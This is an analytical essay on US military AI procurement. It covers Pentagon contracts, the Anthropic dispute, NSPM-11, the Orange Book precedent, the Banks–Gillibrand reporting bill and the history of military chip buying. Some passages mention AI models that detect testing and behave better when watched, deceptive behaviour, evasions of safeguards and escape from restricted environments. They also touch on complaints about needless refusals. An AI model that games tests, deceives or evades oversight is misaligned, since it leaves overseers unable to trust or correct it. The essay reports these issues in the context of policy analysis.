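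If such companies provide 30% of a developer's revenue, the share at stake, *s*, is at least 0.3, and *s*/(1 − *s*) is at least about 0.43. The developer would then be better off accepting a demand unless doing so drove away more than about 43% of its remaining business. That would make the demand about 200 times harder to refuse, even though the Pentagon had not bought anything more.

Anthropic refused anyway, and its revenue kept growing. But this did not fully test the threat, because Judge Lin blocked the ban on contractors within a month and later ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A smaller developer might have given in before a court could act.

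### "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality"

The Pentagon also has to apply White House rules on the political content of AI models. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two principles for the large language models agencies buy, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality." The first means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and admit when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

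On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, told purchasing officials how to apply these rules. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance is mandatory, but each part of the military can adapt the wording to its purchase. Tenaglia supplied three templates. The office that needs a model uses the first to choose what information the supplier must disclose. The second lists the documents for bidders to submit, and the third provides terms for the contract.

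In practice, companies have to supply documents that give officials enough information to judge whether a model follows the principles, but Harper describes no test that the model has to pass. Such a test would be hard to write. Researchers can check whether a model gives the correct boiling point of water, but people who disagree about politics often also disagree about which answer is neutral.

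This requirement might affect developers' general models more easily than a demand for fewer refusals, because it concerns everyday questions and applies across the federal government. Most commercial customers would also like models to admit uncertainty. But a developer could meet much of the requirement by explaining how it already trains its models, or by making a separate version for the government. The exception for judgments that users can readily find out about also gives the developer a reason to disclose its choices instead of changing them.

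### Isolated networks, speed and small devices

Some military requirements follow from where people use the models. A classified network has no open connection to the internet, so a developer cannot update a model there overnight. Anthropic had to train a completely new version of Claude to replace an old one, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers then tested it before allowing its use.

Testing makes the military's models older. If a developer releases a new model every *m* months and approval takes *a* months, then

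average age of the newest approved model = *a* + *m*/2.

If a developer released a model every three months and approval took six, the newest approved model would be seven and a half months old on average. That lag would be shorter than the eight to ten years that once separated military from commercial chips, but AI changes much faster than chips did.

Isolation also limits safeguards. The commercial version of Claude has monitoring that can intervene when it detects a harmful request. In Claude Gov, the monitoring only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. A developer in that position has to rely on the model's training and the customer's honesty, unless it negotiates the kind of access OpenAI describes.

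Even the unclassified GenAI.mil service has lagged behind commercial tools. One official told Vincent that twenty minutes with Claude on a home computer produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official said this was because users could not connect other software to the models, build agents or use AI inside an email inbox. This is only one person's impression, but better models alone would not fix these problems.

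Speed matters more in some jobs than in others, and a fast answer is useful only if it is good enough for the decision that depends on it. Michael said people using the Maven targeting software found xAI's Grok much faster than Claude and ChatGPT, but he was defending the decision to drop Anthropic and gave no measurements.

Small devices impose a stricter limit. A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, and the memory they need is

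memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. One with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 4 gigabytes and could fit on a computer aboard a drone, though it would be far less capable. OpenAI refuses to install models on edge devices such as drones, at least under its agreement with the Pentagon, so the Pentagon has to get models for those devices elsewhere.

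Commercial customers have these needs too. Banks keep sensitive data on closed networks, customers want faster answers, and phone makers want small models. Military orders might help pay for this work, but developers have commercial reasons to do it anyway.

### Three ways to meet a request

A company can respond to a military request by adjusting a finished model, changing its usage rules, or changing how it trains all its models.

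Adjusting a finished model starts with a copy. Engineers train the copy further on examples of the behaviour that the customer wants, which changes some of its parameters. If *θ* stands for the parameters of the general model and *Δ* for the changes, then

military model = *θ* + *Δ*.

The public continues to use *θ*, which the extra training does not change. Engineers can also keep the same parameters and give the military's copy different instructions or filters.

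Changing the usage rules does not change the model. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", the Pentagon would only have gained permission to try those uses. The agreement itself would not have changed Claude Gov's parameters, and the model would still have refused whatever its training led it to refuse.

Changing the shared training alters *θ* itself. A developer might add military manuals to the text all its models learn from, or reward every model for refusing less often. Every version it later builds on that training would inherit the change, including the one a schoolteacher uses to plan lessons.

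| Response | What changes | Who gets the change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust a finished model | A copy, or its filters and instructions | The military | Claude Gov |
| Change usage rules | Contract terms | Customers under that contract | "All lawful uses" |
| Change shared training | The model from which all versions come | Everyone | No publicly confirmed case |

Making a separate version for the Pentagon is usually cheaper than changing the general model, unless other customers want the change too. The same was true of chips once the civilian market had grown. A developer might also change the general model if keeping separate versions became a nuisance.

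The differences between a military copy and the general model can shrink over time. Suppose engineers collect thousands of examples to teach a military model to treat a medic's question about nerve gas as legitimate. If the examples aren't secret, the developer could also use them to train its next general model, which would then be more helpful to hospitals and perhaps also to someone pretending to be a medic. A developer that hopes for future military orders might also design its general model to be easy to adapt for military use, even if the Pentagon hasn't asked for that.

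### Have military requests reached the general models?

The public evidence mainly suggests that AI companies build separate versions of their models for national security work. Anthropic built Claude Gov for national security customers and kept stricter usage rules for everyone else. OpenAI's government programme offers "custom models for national security", according to insideHPC's *OpenAI Wins $200M Contract Targeting Defense Department Efficiency* (2025). Even the disputed refusal clause called for a special version rather than a change to ChatGPT.

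The published contracts and court records do not show that any developer retrained its general model because the Pentagon asked. But this is weak evidence that none has. Much of the contract text is blacked out, The Intercept was still waiting in September for the other companies' agreements on classified networks, and developers rarely explain why they changed their training.

Researchers could look for an effect from outside. They could ask successive public models the same set of sensitive questions and record how often each one refuses. If refusals fell by 4 percentage points at companies that kept their Pentagon contracts and by 1 point at a company without one, the extra fall would be

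4 − 1 = 3 percentage points.

Because Anthropic was excluded, it can serve as a comparison for its rivals, but it is only one company and differs from them in many other ways. Ordinary customers, such as doctors and novelists, have also complained to developers about needless refusals, so a fall in refusals after a military contract might be a response more to those complaints than to the Pentagon.

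## Safety requirements set through contracts

The Pentagon can make safety a condition of its AI contracts, just as it can ask for fewer refusals or faster answers. It can refuse to buy a model that fails a safety test, or to deal with a company that protects its models poorly. This usually needs no new law, because customers can set conditions on what they buy. Checking whether a supplier has met those conditions is harder than setting them.

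### From a requirement to a penalty

A contract enforces safety in four steps. The buyer states its requirements. The supplier provides evidence that the product complies, the buyer runs its own test, and a supplier whose product fails must fix it, pay a penalty or lose the sale. For the first chips, these steps could rely on a failure rate measurable by both sides.

AI safety has no standard numerical measure that a contract can specify, so requirements are hard to define precisely. A contract can require that a model not help anyone make a nerve agent, but two chemists may disagree about whether an answer about pesticides counts as help. Evidence that a model complies is also weak, because the developer usually chooses which tests to report and may have trained the model on similar questions.

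To be 95% sure that a model fails on no more than one request in a million, a buyer needs to test about 3 million requests without a failure. A computer could run that many, provided the buyer can also judge the answers. But the result holds only for requests like the ones sampled, and people search for wordings that get round a model's safeguards and share them, which nobody does with the temperature at which a chip breaks. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, and a model that behaves better during tests can pass without being safe.

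Penalties work only if the supplier expects to be caught. Suppose a safety measure costs *C* a year, the buyer has a chance *p* of noticing that it is missing, and the supplier would then lose *L*. A supplier that cares only about money complies if

*C* < *p* × *L*.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon might leave the company at most about $44 million a year after the cost of serving it. If the Pentagon had a one-in-four chance of noticing that OpenAI had skipped the required safety measure, the threat of losing the agreement would justify spending at most $11 million a year on the measure. Doubling the chance of detection would raise that limit as much as doubling the contract. The threat also works only if the buyer is willing to carry it out, and a commander who relies on a model during a war is unlikely to give it up over a failed test.

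### The Orange Book

The Pentagon tried all four steps on computer security in the 1980s. People often shared a computer that held files some of them were not cleared to read. In 1983 the Pentagon published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after its cover. A revised version became a Pentagon standard in 1985. The Pentagon wanted manufacturers to build protection into ordinary commercial products so that it would not have to pay for special ones.

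| Class | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| D | None (for products that failed to reach a higher class) |
| C1 | Users log in and can control who reads their files |
| C2 | The system identifies each person and records what they do |
| B1 | The system labels data by secrecy and enforces the labels, whatever a file's owner wants |
| B2 | Designers write a formal model of the security rules and search for hidden leaks |
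| B3 | The part that enforces the rules is small and simple enough to analyse thoroughly |
| A1 | As B3, with mathematical proof that the design follows the rules |

Each class included the requirements of the classes below it. The lower classes mostly required features, and the higher ones increasingly required evidence that the features worked.

Some of that evidence was numerical. A program with access to secrets can leak them by, for example, filling and emptying a disk in a pattern that another program can observe. The Orange Book treated a hidden channel of more than 100 bits per second as fast, and one of less than 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. A 2,000-character page, at 8 bits per character, would take under three minutes to leak at the higher rate and about four and a half hours at the lower one.

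The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), evaluated products without charging the manufacturers and published a list of those that passed. Separate rules told military offices which class to buy. Officials scored the most secret data on the system and the clearance of its least-cleared user, then subtracted:

risk index = data score − clearance score.

A computer that held Top Secret data (scored 5) and served people with Secret clearances (scored 3) had an index of 2, which is 5 minus 3, and needed class B2. An index of 3 required B3, and an index of 4 required A1. In 1987, a federal policy also required agencies to provide C2 protection within five years on shared computers that held sensitive information, a requirement officials called "C2 by '92".

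Manufacturers responded well to the C2 rule. Banks and other businesses also wanted individual logins and records of who had done what, so the features helped sell computers outside government. Manufacturers responded less well to the higher classes. Honeywell's SCOMP earned the first A1 rating in 1984, but only a handful of products followed. Digital Equipment Corporation worked for most of the 1980s on an A1 system for its VAX computers, then cancelled it in 1990 because it expected too few sales.

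The Pentagon's behaviour was partly to blame. An office that didn't want an expensive B2 computer could give every user the highest clearance, which reduced the risk index to zero and made C2 sufficient. The people who wrote the standard didn't have to pay for the computers or make old software run on them. Export rules also discouraged manufacturers by treating systems above B2 as munitions, which made them harder to sell abroad.

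Evaluation was slow as well. Microsoft released Windows NT 4.0 in 1996 but did not receive its C2 rating until December 1999, less than three months before Windows 2000 went on sale. If an AI developer released a model every three months and approval took as long as it did for NT 4.0, the newest approved model would be about three and a half years old on average. The NSA did introduce a quicker procedure for updated versions of some products, in which the manufacturer's own trained staff did much of the checking.

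By the 1990s the Orange Book no longer matched the way people used computers. It was designed mainly for a single shared machine, and the C2 rating that a version of Windows NT earned in 1995 covered only a computer without a network connection. European governments had meanwhile written their own criteria, so a manufacturer could face several evaluations of one product. The United States, Canada and several European countries replaced their separate criteria with the Common Criteria, under which commercial laboratories do much of the testing. The Pentagon formally cancelled the Orange Book in 2002.

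The Orange Book helped spread basic protections that civilians wanted anyway, but it did not create a market for the most secure systems. An AI standard would face the same commercial problem and a harder technical one, because AI safety is less clearly defined than file secrecy was for evaluators in the 1980s.

### Assurance in NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gives new instructions on AI for the military and the intelligence agencies. One of its four policies, "assurance", is that AI should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. This definition would work for a chip, but someone else has to decide what counts as a failure when a model summarises an intelligence report.

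The Pentagon, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. They also had to write a joint strategy setting basic security practices. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the four policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

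The memorandum is more specific about control. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects a unit from losing a tool mid-operation, but it could also stop a developer from quickly withdrawing a model that turns out to have a dangerous fault. OpenAI says its agreement for classified work lets it update its own filters, which may be hard to reconcile with a strict reading of this requirement.

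Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors, and officials can grant exceptions for up to a year. In principle, a company that kept supplying unreliable models could lose its contracts, but Crowell & Moring reads the clause as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

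NSPM-11 also replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), NSPM-11 kept the earlier language about human accountability but dropped requirements for several layers of review before deployment. The government has therefore asked for better tests while removing some of the reviews in which officials had to look at the results.

### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

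The Pentagon has a separate policy, Directive 3000.09, for weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. It issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires testing and requires that people be able to step in if a weapon behaves in unintended ways. Senior officials review a new weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. The Deputy Secretary can waive either review if there is an urgent military need, Breaking Defense (2023) reported.

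Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 for still allowing waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative provision in the AGORA database of AI rules, would at least require the Secretary of Defense to give notice of waivers.

The directive binds the military, not its suppliers, so it affects a developer only when an officer turns it into a specification. It gives officers limited guidance on what to specify. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the directive has detailed procedures for missiles and drones but no specific testing protocols for AI. Its definitions pose a similar problem. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike should count as part of the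 weapon. Otherwise, a model that recommends targets to an officer might avoid the reviews that a drone must pass.

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. Yearly reviews suit a fast-changing technology, though they give each administration a regular opportunity to loosen the rules. Three days before the memorandum, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had proposed a bill to put firmer limits into law. According to another article in Small Wars Journal (2026), the bill would allow a few categories of autonomous weapon, such as those that intercept missiles or defend a site against mass attacks. Congress would have to approve any others by name.

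### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

In October 2026, Gillibrand and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed a narrower bill about AI suppliers, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would give the Secretary of Defense 180 days after enactment to write reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

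| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Describe security practices, and who has access to model weights and training | Set by the Pentagon's rules |
| Report past evasions of safeguards, unprompted actions by models and other worrying behaviour | Set by the Pentagon's rules |
| Report a national security incident, such as theft of weights | 72 hours after discovery |
| Report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model | Seven days after discovering that it is material |
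| Certify that earlier information is still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |

Model weights are a model's parameters, so anyone who copies them has the model.

The 72-hour reporting deadline starts when the company discovers an incident, but the seven-day deadline starts only when it discovers that a problem is material. Engineers might see a model mislead a tester in March and argue until May about whether that is material, and the company would still be on time if it reported within a week of their deciding that it was. Gillibrand's bill from June gives examples of what should count, including deceptive behaviour and unexpected skill at cyberattacks. The Pentagon could shorten the delay by defining in advance which behaviour is always material.

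The 90-day certification deals with short product cycles better than the Orange Book did. If a developer releases a model every three months, each certificate covers about one generation, whereas a C2 rating could take longer to obtain than the product stayed current. But the company certifies itself, so unless the Pentagon checks some of the answers, the bill provides the second of the four steps without the third.

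The four agreements of 2025 would meet the $100 million threshold based on their spending ceilings, but OpenAI's would fall far short if the Pentagon counted only the money it had legally committed. A company could also try to stay under the threshold by splitting its work into smaller contracts.

Banks presents the bill mainly as protection against spies, and Gillibrand presents it as a guardrail against catastrophic failures. One bill can serve both aims because a stolen model and a deceptive model can each harm the military, and the Pentagon will probably learn of either only if the company reports it.

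The bill has not yet become law, and its best chance is probably to be included in the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress nearly always passes. According to Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks has worked on reporting rules in that legislation. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). If Congress doesn't pass the bill, on its own or as part of another, before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

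House members have worked on weaker or related measures. In June Representative Jackson of Texas offered the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), under which the Pentagon would advise AI contractors on vetting staff, controlling access and spotting unusual activity. The advice would be explicitly voluntary. A draft section from the House Armed Services Committee would create a Pentagon programme to report, track and fix AI incidents, and officials could file the companies' reports there.

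### Duties on a product and duties on a company

Some safety requirements apply only to the model that the Pentagon buys, and others apply to everything the company does.

| Requirement | Applies to | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Read military maps accurately | The model sold to the Pentagon | Military users |
| Get approval before changing an installed model | The model sold to the Pentagon | Military users |
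| Protect weights from theft | The company's shared systems | Anyone a thief could harm with the model |
| Check staff who can reach the weights | The company's shared systems | The same people |
| Report deceptive behaviour in any model | The company's research | The Pentagon, and other users if the company fixes the fault |

A developer can meet some safety requirements in a military contract by adjusting a copy of its model, so its other customers may never notice. The effects of a requirement to prevent model theft are harder to confine to the military. A thief who copies a general-purpose model can remove its safeguards with further training, then use it for fraud or to attack a hospital's computers. Preventing the theft therefore also protects hospitals that have never bought any AI.

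Guarding only the military copy would achieve very little. Suppose a company keeps the weights of a model in *k* places, and each has an independent chance *p* of a successful theft in a year. Then

chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If copies of a model's weights are kept in 20 places, each with an independent 1% chance of theft, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is about 18%. Making the Pentagon's copy perfectly secure reduces that only to about 17%, while halving the chance of theft everywhere reduces it to about 10%. A requirement to protect the weights therefore has to cover the whole company to reduce the risk much, even if the Pentagon cares only about its own secrets.

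The Banks–Gillibrand bill is mostly of this second kind, whereas Directive 3000.09 concerns particular weapons. NSPM-11 contains both kinds. Its clause on disabling or changing a model concerns systems the government uses. The memorandum also directs agencies to help willing companies improve their general security by sharing intelligence on threats, vetting staff and staging practice attacks. A separate bill from Senators Young and Kelly would have the NSA write guidance on protecting model weights, according to ExecutiveGov.

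Regulation could impose the same duties on developers that sell nothing to the Pentagon. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026), a bill to regulate frontier developers, includes theft of model weights and loss of control among its "critical safety incidents" in its July 2026 text. But it excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. Military contracts could therefore cover some dangers that regulation might leave out.

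The third route is voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

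Outside audits could provide the independent check that self-certification lacks, and would cover the whole company. However, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. Auditors who depend on the company for their fees may also hesitate to fail it, a familiar problem in financial auditing. Companies do not lose contracts for breaking voluntary promises, but the Pentagon could change that by requiring a satisfactory audit before it renews an agreement.

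### How much a small customer can demand

A government customer that provides about 0.2% of OpenAI's revenue has little power to insist on a requirement that would drive other customers away. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says that the government cannot easily give up a technology it did not design and cannot replicate. Switching to another developer helps only if that developer accepts the requirement.

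However, few civilian customers would leave a developer because it guarded its weights better, so the main obstacle is cost. Suppose the reports require 30 employees at $500,000 each, or $15 million a year. That is about a third of the $44 million that OpenAI might keep if the Pentagon spent up to the contract's ceiling, and more than seven times the $2.0 million that the Pentagon had committed. A developer might accept these duties in the hope of larger orders, but it would not rebuild its data centres to keep out a foreign intelligence service for this contract alone. It might do so to protect its commercial business, in which case the Pentagon's requirement could bring the work forward or settle an argument inside the company.

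### A buyer that also wants fewer limits

The Pentagon is an unlikely source of AI safety requirements. It asked OpenAI for minimal refusals and tried to exclude Anthropic after the company kept two limits on military use. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a continuation of this approach, with only "lip service" to privacy and civil liberties.

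The Pentagon objects mostly to safeguards that restrict what it can do. It does not want model weights to be stolen or models to invent enemy positions, so it can sincerely demand security and reliability while opposing a supplier's limits on surveillance. Civilians would benefit from some of those demands, but they would need courts or Congress to protect them from the Pentagon's own misuse of AI.

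The two kinds of safeguard can overlap. A developer that monitors how people use a model may catch both a spy and an officer breaking the rules, and one that can switch off a faulty model can also refuse service. A company that discloses deceptive behaviour by its model might give a hostile official grounds to cancel its contract, so it may prefer not to look very hard for such behaviour. American aviation has dealt with a comparable problem since the 1970s through a reporting system run by NASA, in which pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The Pentagon could offer AI companies similar protection for honest reports and still punish companies that hide incidents.

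### Secret results

Much of what the Pentagon learns would stay secret. NSPM-11 has a classified annex, and its test methods go to the White House before any publication. A hospital using the same general model as the Pentagon might never hear that military testers had found a serious fault in it.

Congress may have to ask the officials who receive contractors' safety reports whether those reports are any good. On 20 November 2026, Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House immediately about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, contractors must also withhold communications that officials decide are covered by executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some discussions confidential.

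Some secrecy is sensible because publishing a fault before engineers have repaired it can help attackers. A company-wide repair also protects civilians who know nothing about it. Officials published Orange Book ratings without revealing everything behind them, and the Pentagon could do the same for AI once a fault is fixed. CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reported that in October Senators Cantwell and Rounds asked the administration for mandatory safety standards and independent tests, including tests of whether models can escape from restricted environments. A civilian agency could publish its test results more easily than the Pentagon could.

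### Who would do the testing

The number of evaluators does not have to be large. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies for its classified networks. If each company submitted a new model every three months, and five people spent three months on each one, the Pentagon would need 40 evaluators. It would be hard to find 40 people who understand frontier models well enough to catch what the developer missed, because developers can pay them much more.

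NSPM-11 directs agencies to use special hiring and pay rules and to begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts. It also proposes a test range for military AI, if Congress funds it. Many of the best-qualified reservists would probably work for the companies whose models need testing, so officials would have to keep them from testing their employers' products and perhaps those of close competitors. Outside auditors could do some of the work, but the Pentagon would still need enough experts of its own to recognise a poor audit.

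## Which companies gain and which are shut out

In 1955, five of the ten largest American transistor makers were electrical companies that also made vacuum tubes, the devices that transistors replaced. By 1975, only one of the five, RCA, was among the ten largest chip makers, according to rankings reprinted by Slomovic. Military orders helped newer companies overtake the older ones, but some companies that won these orders still fell behind.

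### How newer firms overtook the tube makers

*Silicon Valley Chip off the Old Detroit Bloc* (Klepper, 2007) reproduces Tilton's estimates of each company's share of the American semiconductor market, which included transistors as well as chips.

| Company | 1957 | 1960 | 1963 | 1966 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six tube makers together | 29% | 34% | 21% | 23% |
| Texas Instruments | 20% | 20% | 18% | 17% |
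| Fairchild | No figure | 5% | 9% | 13% |
| Motorola | No figure | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| Transitron | 12% | 9% | 3% | 3% |
| Hughes | 11% | 5% | No figure | No figure |

(The tube makers' totals for 1963 and 1966 leave out Raytheon and Sylvania, for which there are no figures, so the true totals were probably a little higher.)

Texas Instruments outsold every tube maker in 1957, a year before Kilby demonstrated his chip. Its share then slipped, and Fairchild and Motorola later gained share.

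The newer firms did best in the part of the market that mattered most to the armed forces. A late-1950s *Time* article, *Transistor Transition*, reported that RCA, General Electric and Sylvania dominated transistors for consumer products, while smaller companies led in many high-quality types. Most consumer transistors used germanium. *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999) explains that weapons needed silicon because it worked over a wider range of temperatures.

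Companies that had learned to work with silicon for military customers had a head start when other customers began to want it. In 1957 the average silicon transistor cost $17.81, nearly ten times as much as a germanium one. Silicon made up less than 4% of the transistors sold but about a quarter of their value. By 1965 the average price of a silicon transistor had fallen to 86 cents, and silicon made up almost 60% of the value of transistors sold. Fairchild's planar process, which made mass production of chips practical, worked on silicon but not on germanium.

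The military bought more from newcomers than other customers did, but not by much. In 1959 new firms made 69% of semiconductor sales to the military and 63% of all sales. The government bought about 45% of semiconductors that year, so if *x* is the new firms' share of sales to everyone else,

0.45 × 69% + 0.55 × *x* = 63%,

which makes *x* about 58%. The newcomers were already ahead with private customers too.

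The older firms fell behind even though they spent more on research, relative to sales, than the new firms did. In 1959, the tube makers and Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, spent about 27 cents on semiconductor research for every dollar of sales, counting both government funds and their own. The new firms spent 12 cents.

Fairchild shows how an early order could help a newcomer. Heinrich (2002), in *Cold War Armory*, reports that Fairchild's first contract, in October 1957, was for transistors to replace vacuum tubes in a bomber's electronics. A year later the company won a $1.5 million order for transistors for the Minuteman missile. It greatly improved its manufacturing to meet the missile's reliability requirements, and according to Heinrich, its Minuteman profits helped pay for the planar process.

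Noyce was much less keen on military research money, which he said never exceeded 4% of Fairchild's research budget. He thought officers rarely knew enough about semiconductors to judge the work. Refusing the money also let Fairchild keep rights that the government might otherwise have claimed.

Texas Instruments received more direct help. According to American Affairs' *How Intel’s Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis*, the Air Force paid for most of the company's first advanced chip factory in 1961. The factory used Fairchild's planar process, so public money helped one newcomer adopt another's invention.

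Other military suppliers did badly. Hughes had started making semiconductors for its own weapon-control systems, but its market share more than halved between 1957 and 1960. Transitron was the only extra supplier that delivered Apollo's chips on time, yet its market share fell from 12% to 3%. Philco made most of the chips for the later Apollo computer, then bought a young Californian chip company, cancelled its employees' stock options and moved it to Philadelphia. Some of the staff left in 1967 to start a rival, and within two years Philco had left the industry.

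### How know-how spread

A weapon designed around one company's chip could be delayed for months if that company had trouble making it. The Pentagon therefore required suppliers to find a second source, another American manufacturer that could make an electronically identical part. Mowery explains that firms had to exchange designs and enough knowledge of their production methods for the two versions to match. A company that won an order with a new circuit might have to teach a competitor how to make it.

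New companies often liked this arrangement. Slomovic notes that customers were more willing to design a product around a small firm's chip if a larger firm also made it. A small firm could also earn steady income by making another company's chip while it looked for customers for its own.

Knowledge spread through patent licensing as well as second-source rules. AT&T, which owned the main transistor patents, licensed them widely and invited other companies to learn the technology. In 1951, 139 industry representatives attended a meeting at Bell Laboratories, and the military paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings. Mowery attributes AT&T's openness largely to a government antitrust case against it. Langlois and Steinmueller put more weight on the company's hope that other firms' improvements would benefit its telephone network. Texas Instruments and Fairchild later licensed their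 chip patents to anyone who would pay 2% to 4% of chip profits.

Engineers also took knowledge with them when they changed jobs. Klepper counts 24 companies founded by people from Fairchild, including Intel and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). Another, Signetics, began in 1961 because Fairchild was reluctant to push a product that might compete with its own customers. Signetics later supplied chips for Minuteman II. By choosing Fairchild, the government unintentionally helped create some of Fairchild's competitors.

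Governments elsewhere mostly bought from established firms. Mowery reports that Western European defence ministries did so, and Japan's state telephone company bought from only four main suppliers. European companies fell behind in silicon, although Langlois and Steinmueller attribute much of that to customers who wanted radios rather than missiles or computers. But Japanese companies led the world in memory chips by the early 1980s, so a short list of suppliers does not always hold an industry back.

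By then the Pentagon found it harder to make American firms share technology. In its VHSIC programme to develop faster military chips, officials wanted the results to reach other defence contractors, but the participants wanted to keep them from competitors. According to Slomovic, IBM combined the new technology with its proprietary methods, which the Pentagon could not force it to disclose. Intel refused to take part. In late 1988 it was about to launch the 80486, a commercial processor with more than a million transistors.

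### A large supplier that played down its role

Once private customers dominated the market, a company could sell a lot to the military without being mainly a military company (Heinrich gives figures for 1978).

| Company | Chip sales to military and aerospace contractors | Share of the company's chip sales |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments | $63.5 million | 11% |
| National Semiconductor | $39.0 million | 15% |
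| Motorola | $32.0 million | 11% |
| AMD | $30.0 million | 30% |
| Signetics | $30.0 million | 15% |
| Fairchild | $24.5 million | 9% |
| Harris | $24.0 million | 27% |

Texas Instruments sold twice as much as AMD to military customers but depended on them much less. AMD was the Pentagon's fifth-largest direct supplier of chips in 1991, but when antiwar protesters were targeting military contractors in Silicon Valley that year, an AMD spokesperson worried about publicity that would make the company "look like a major player in the military-industrial complex". The spokesperson had a point, since the military's share of the chip market was under 10% by the 1990s, and even a leading supplier could have been a small part of the arms business.

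Heavy dependence on military orders could be dangerous. Varian, a Californian maker of microwave tubes for radar, relied on the military for 65% of its business when the Pentagon cut its purchases in 1963. It reported a $1 million loss the next year, and its attempts to move into civilian markets went poorly.

### The eight companies of May 2026

In May 2026, the Pentagon reached agreements for AI on classified networks with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection AI and SpaceX. SpaceX had taken over xAI, the developer of Grok, in February. Anthropic, which had supplied much of the Pentagon's classified AI, was not among them because of its dispute over limits on military use.

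The eight companies offer different products. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle matter to the Pentagon largely because they run data centres, and Nvidia is best known for its processors. Some also own stakes in others. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, and Nvidia led a $2 billion investment in Reflection in October 2025.

The Pentagon has also added suppliers to GenAI.mil, its unclassified AI service for staff. The service opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and within about two months the Pentagon had announced that Grok and ChatGPT would join it. Michael said the Pentagon was using several models because the leading developer keeps changing, which had made relying on one a mistake.

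Having several suppliers also protects the military if one of them fails or leaves. If each of two models has an independent 10% chance of becoming unavailable in a year, the chance of losing both is 1%. But if both run in the same cloud, which has its own 5% chance of failing, the chance of losing both rises to about 6%. Adding more models does little to reduce the 5% risk from the cloud.

Buying several models differs from requiring a second source. A chip maker had to show its second source how to make the same part, but OpenAI does not have to show Google how it trains ChatGPT. The Pentagon gets competition and a backup, while each company keeps its know-how. But the backup is not an exact replacement. Two models can give different answers to the same request, so officers have to test a planning tool again after changing the model inside it.

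### What favours a few suppliers

A company needs a security clearance to do classified work, and a newcomer can get one only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it. The company then needs cleared engineers and a data centre approved for secret information, and it has to pay for most of this no matter how little the military buys.

These fixed costs limit how many suppliers a small market can support. If classified sales total *R* a year, companies keep a fraction *m* of each sale after the cost of serving the customer, and each must spend *F* a year on security, then

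number of suppliers that can break even = *m* × *R* / *F*.

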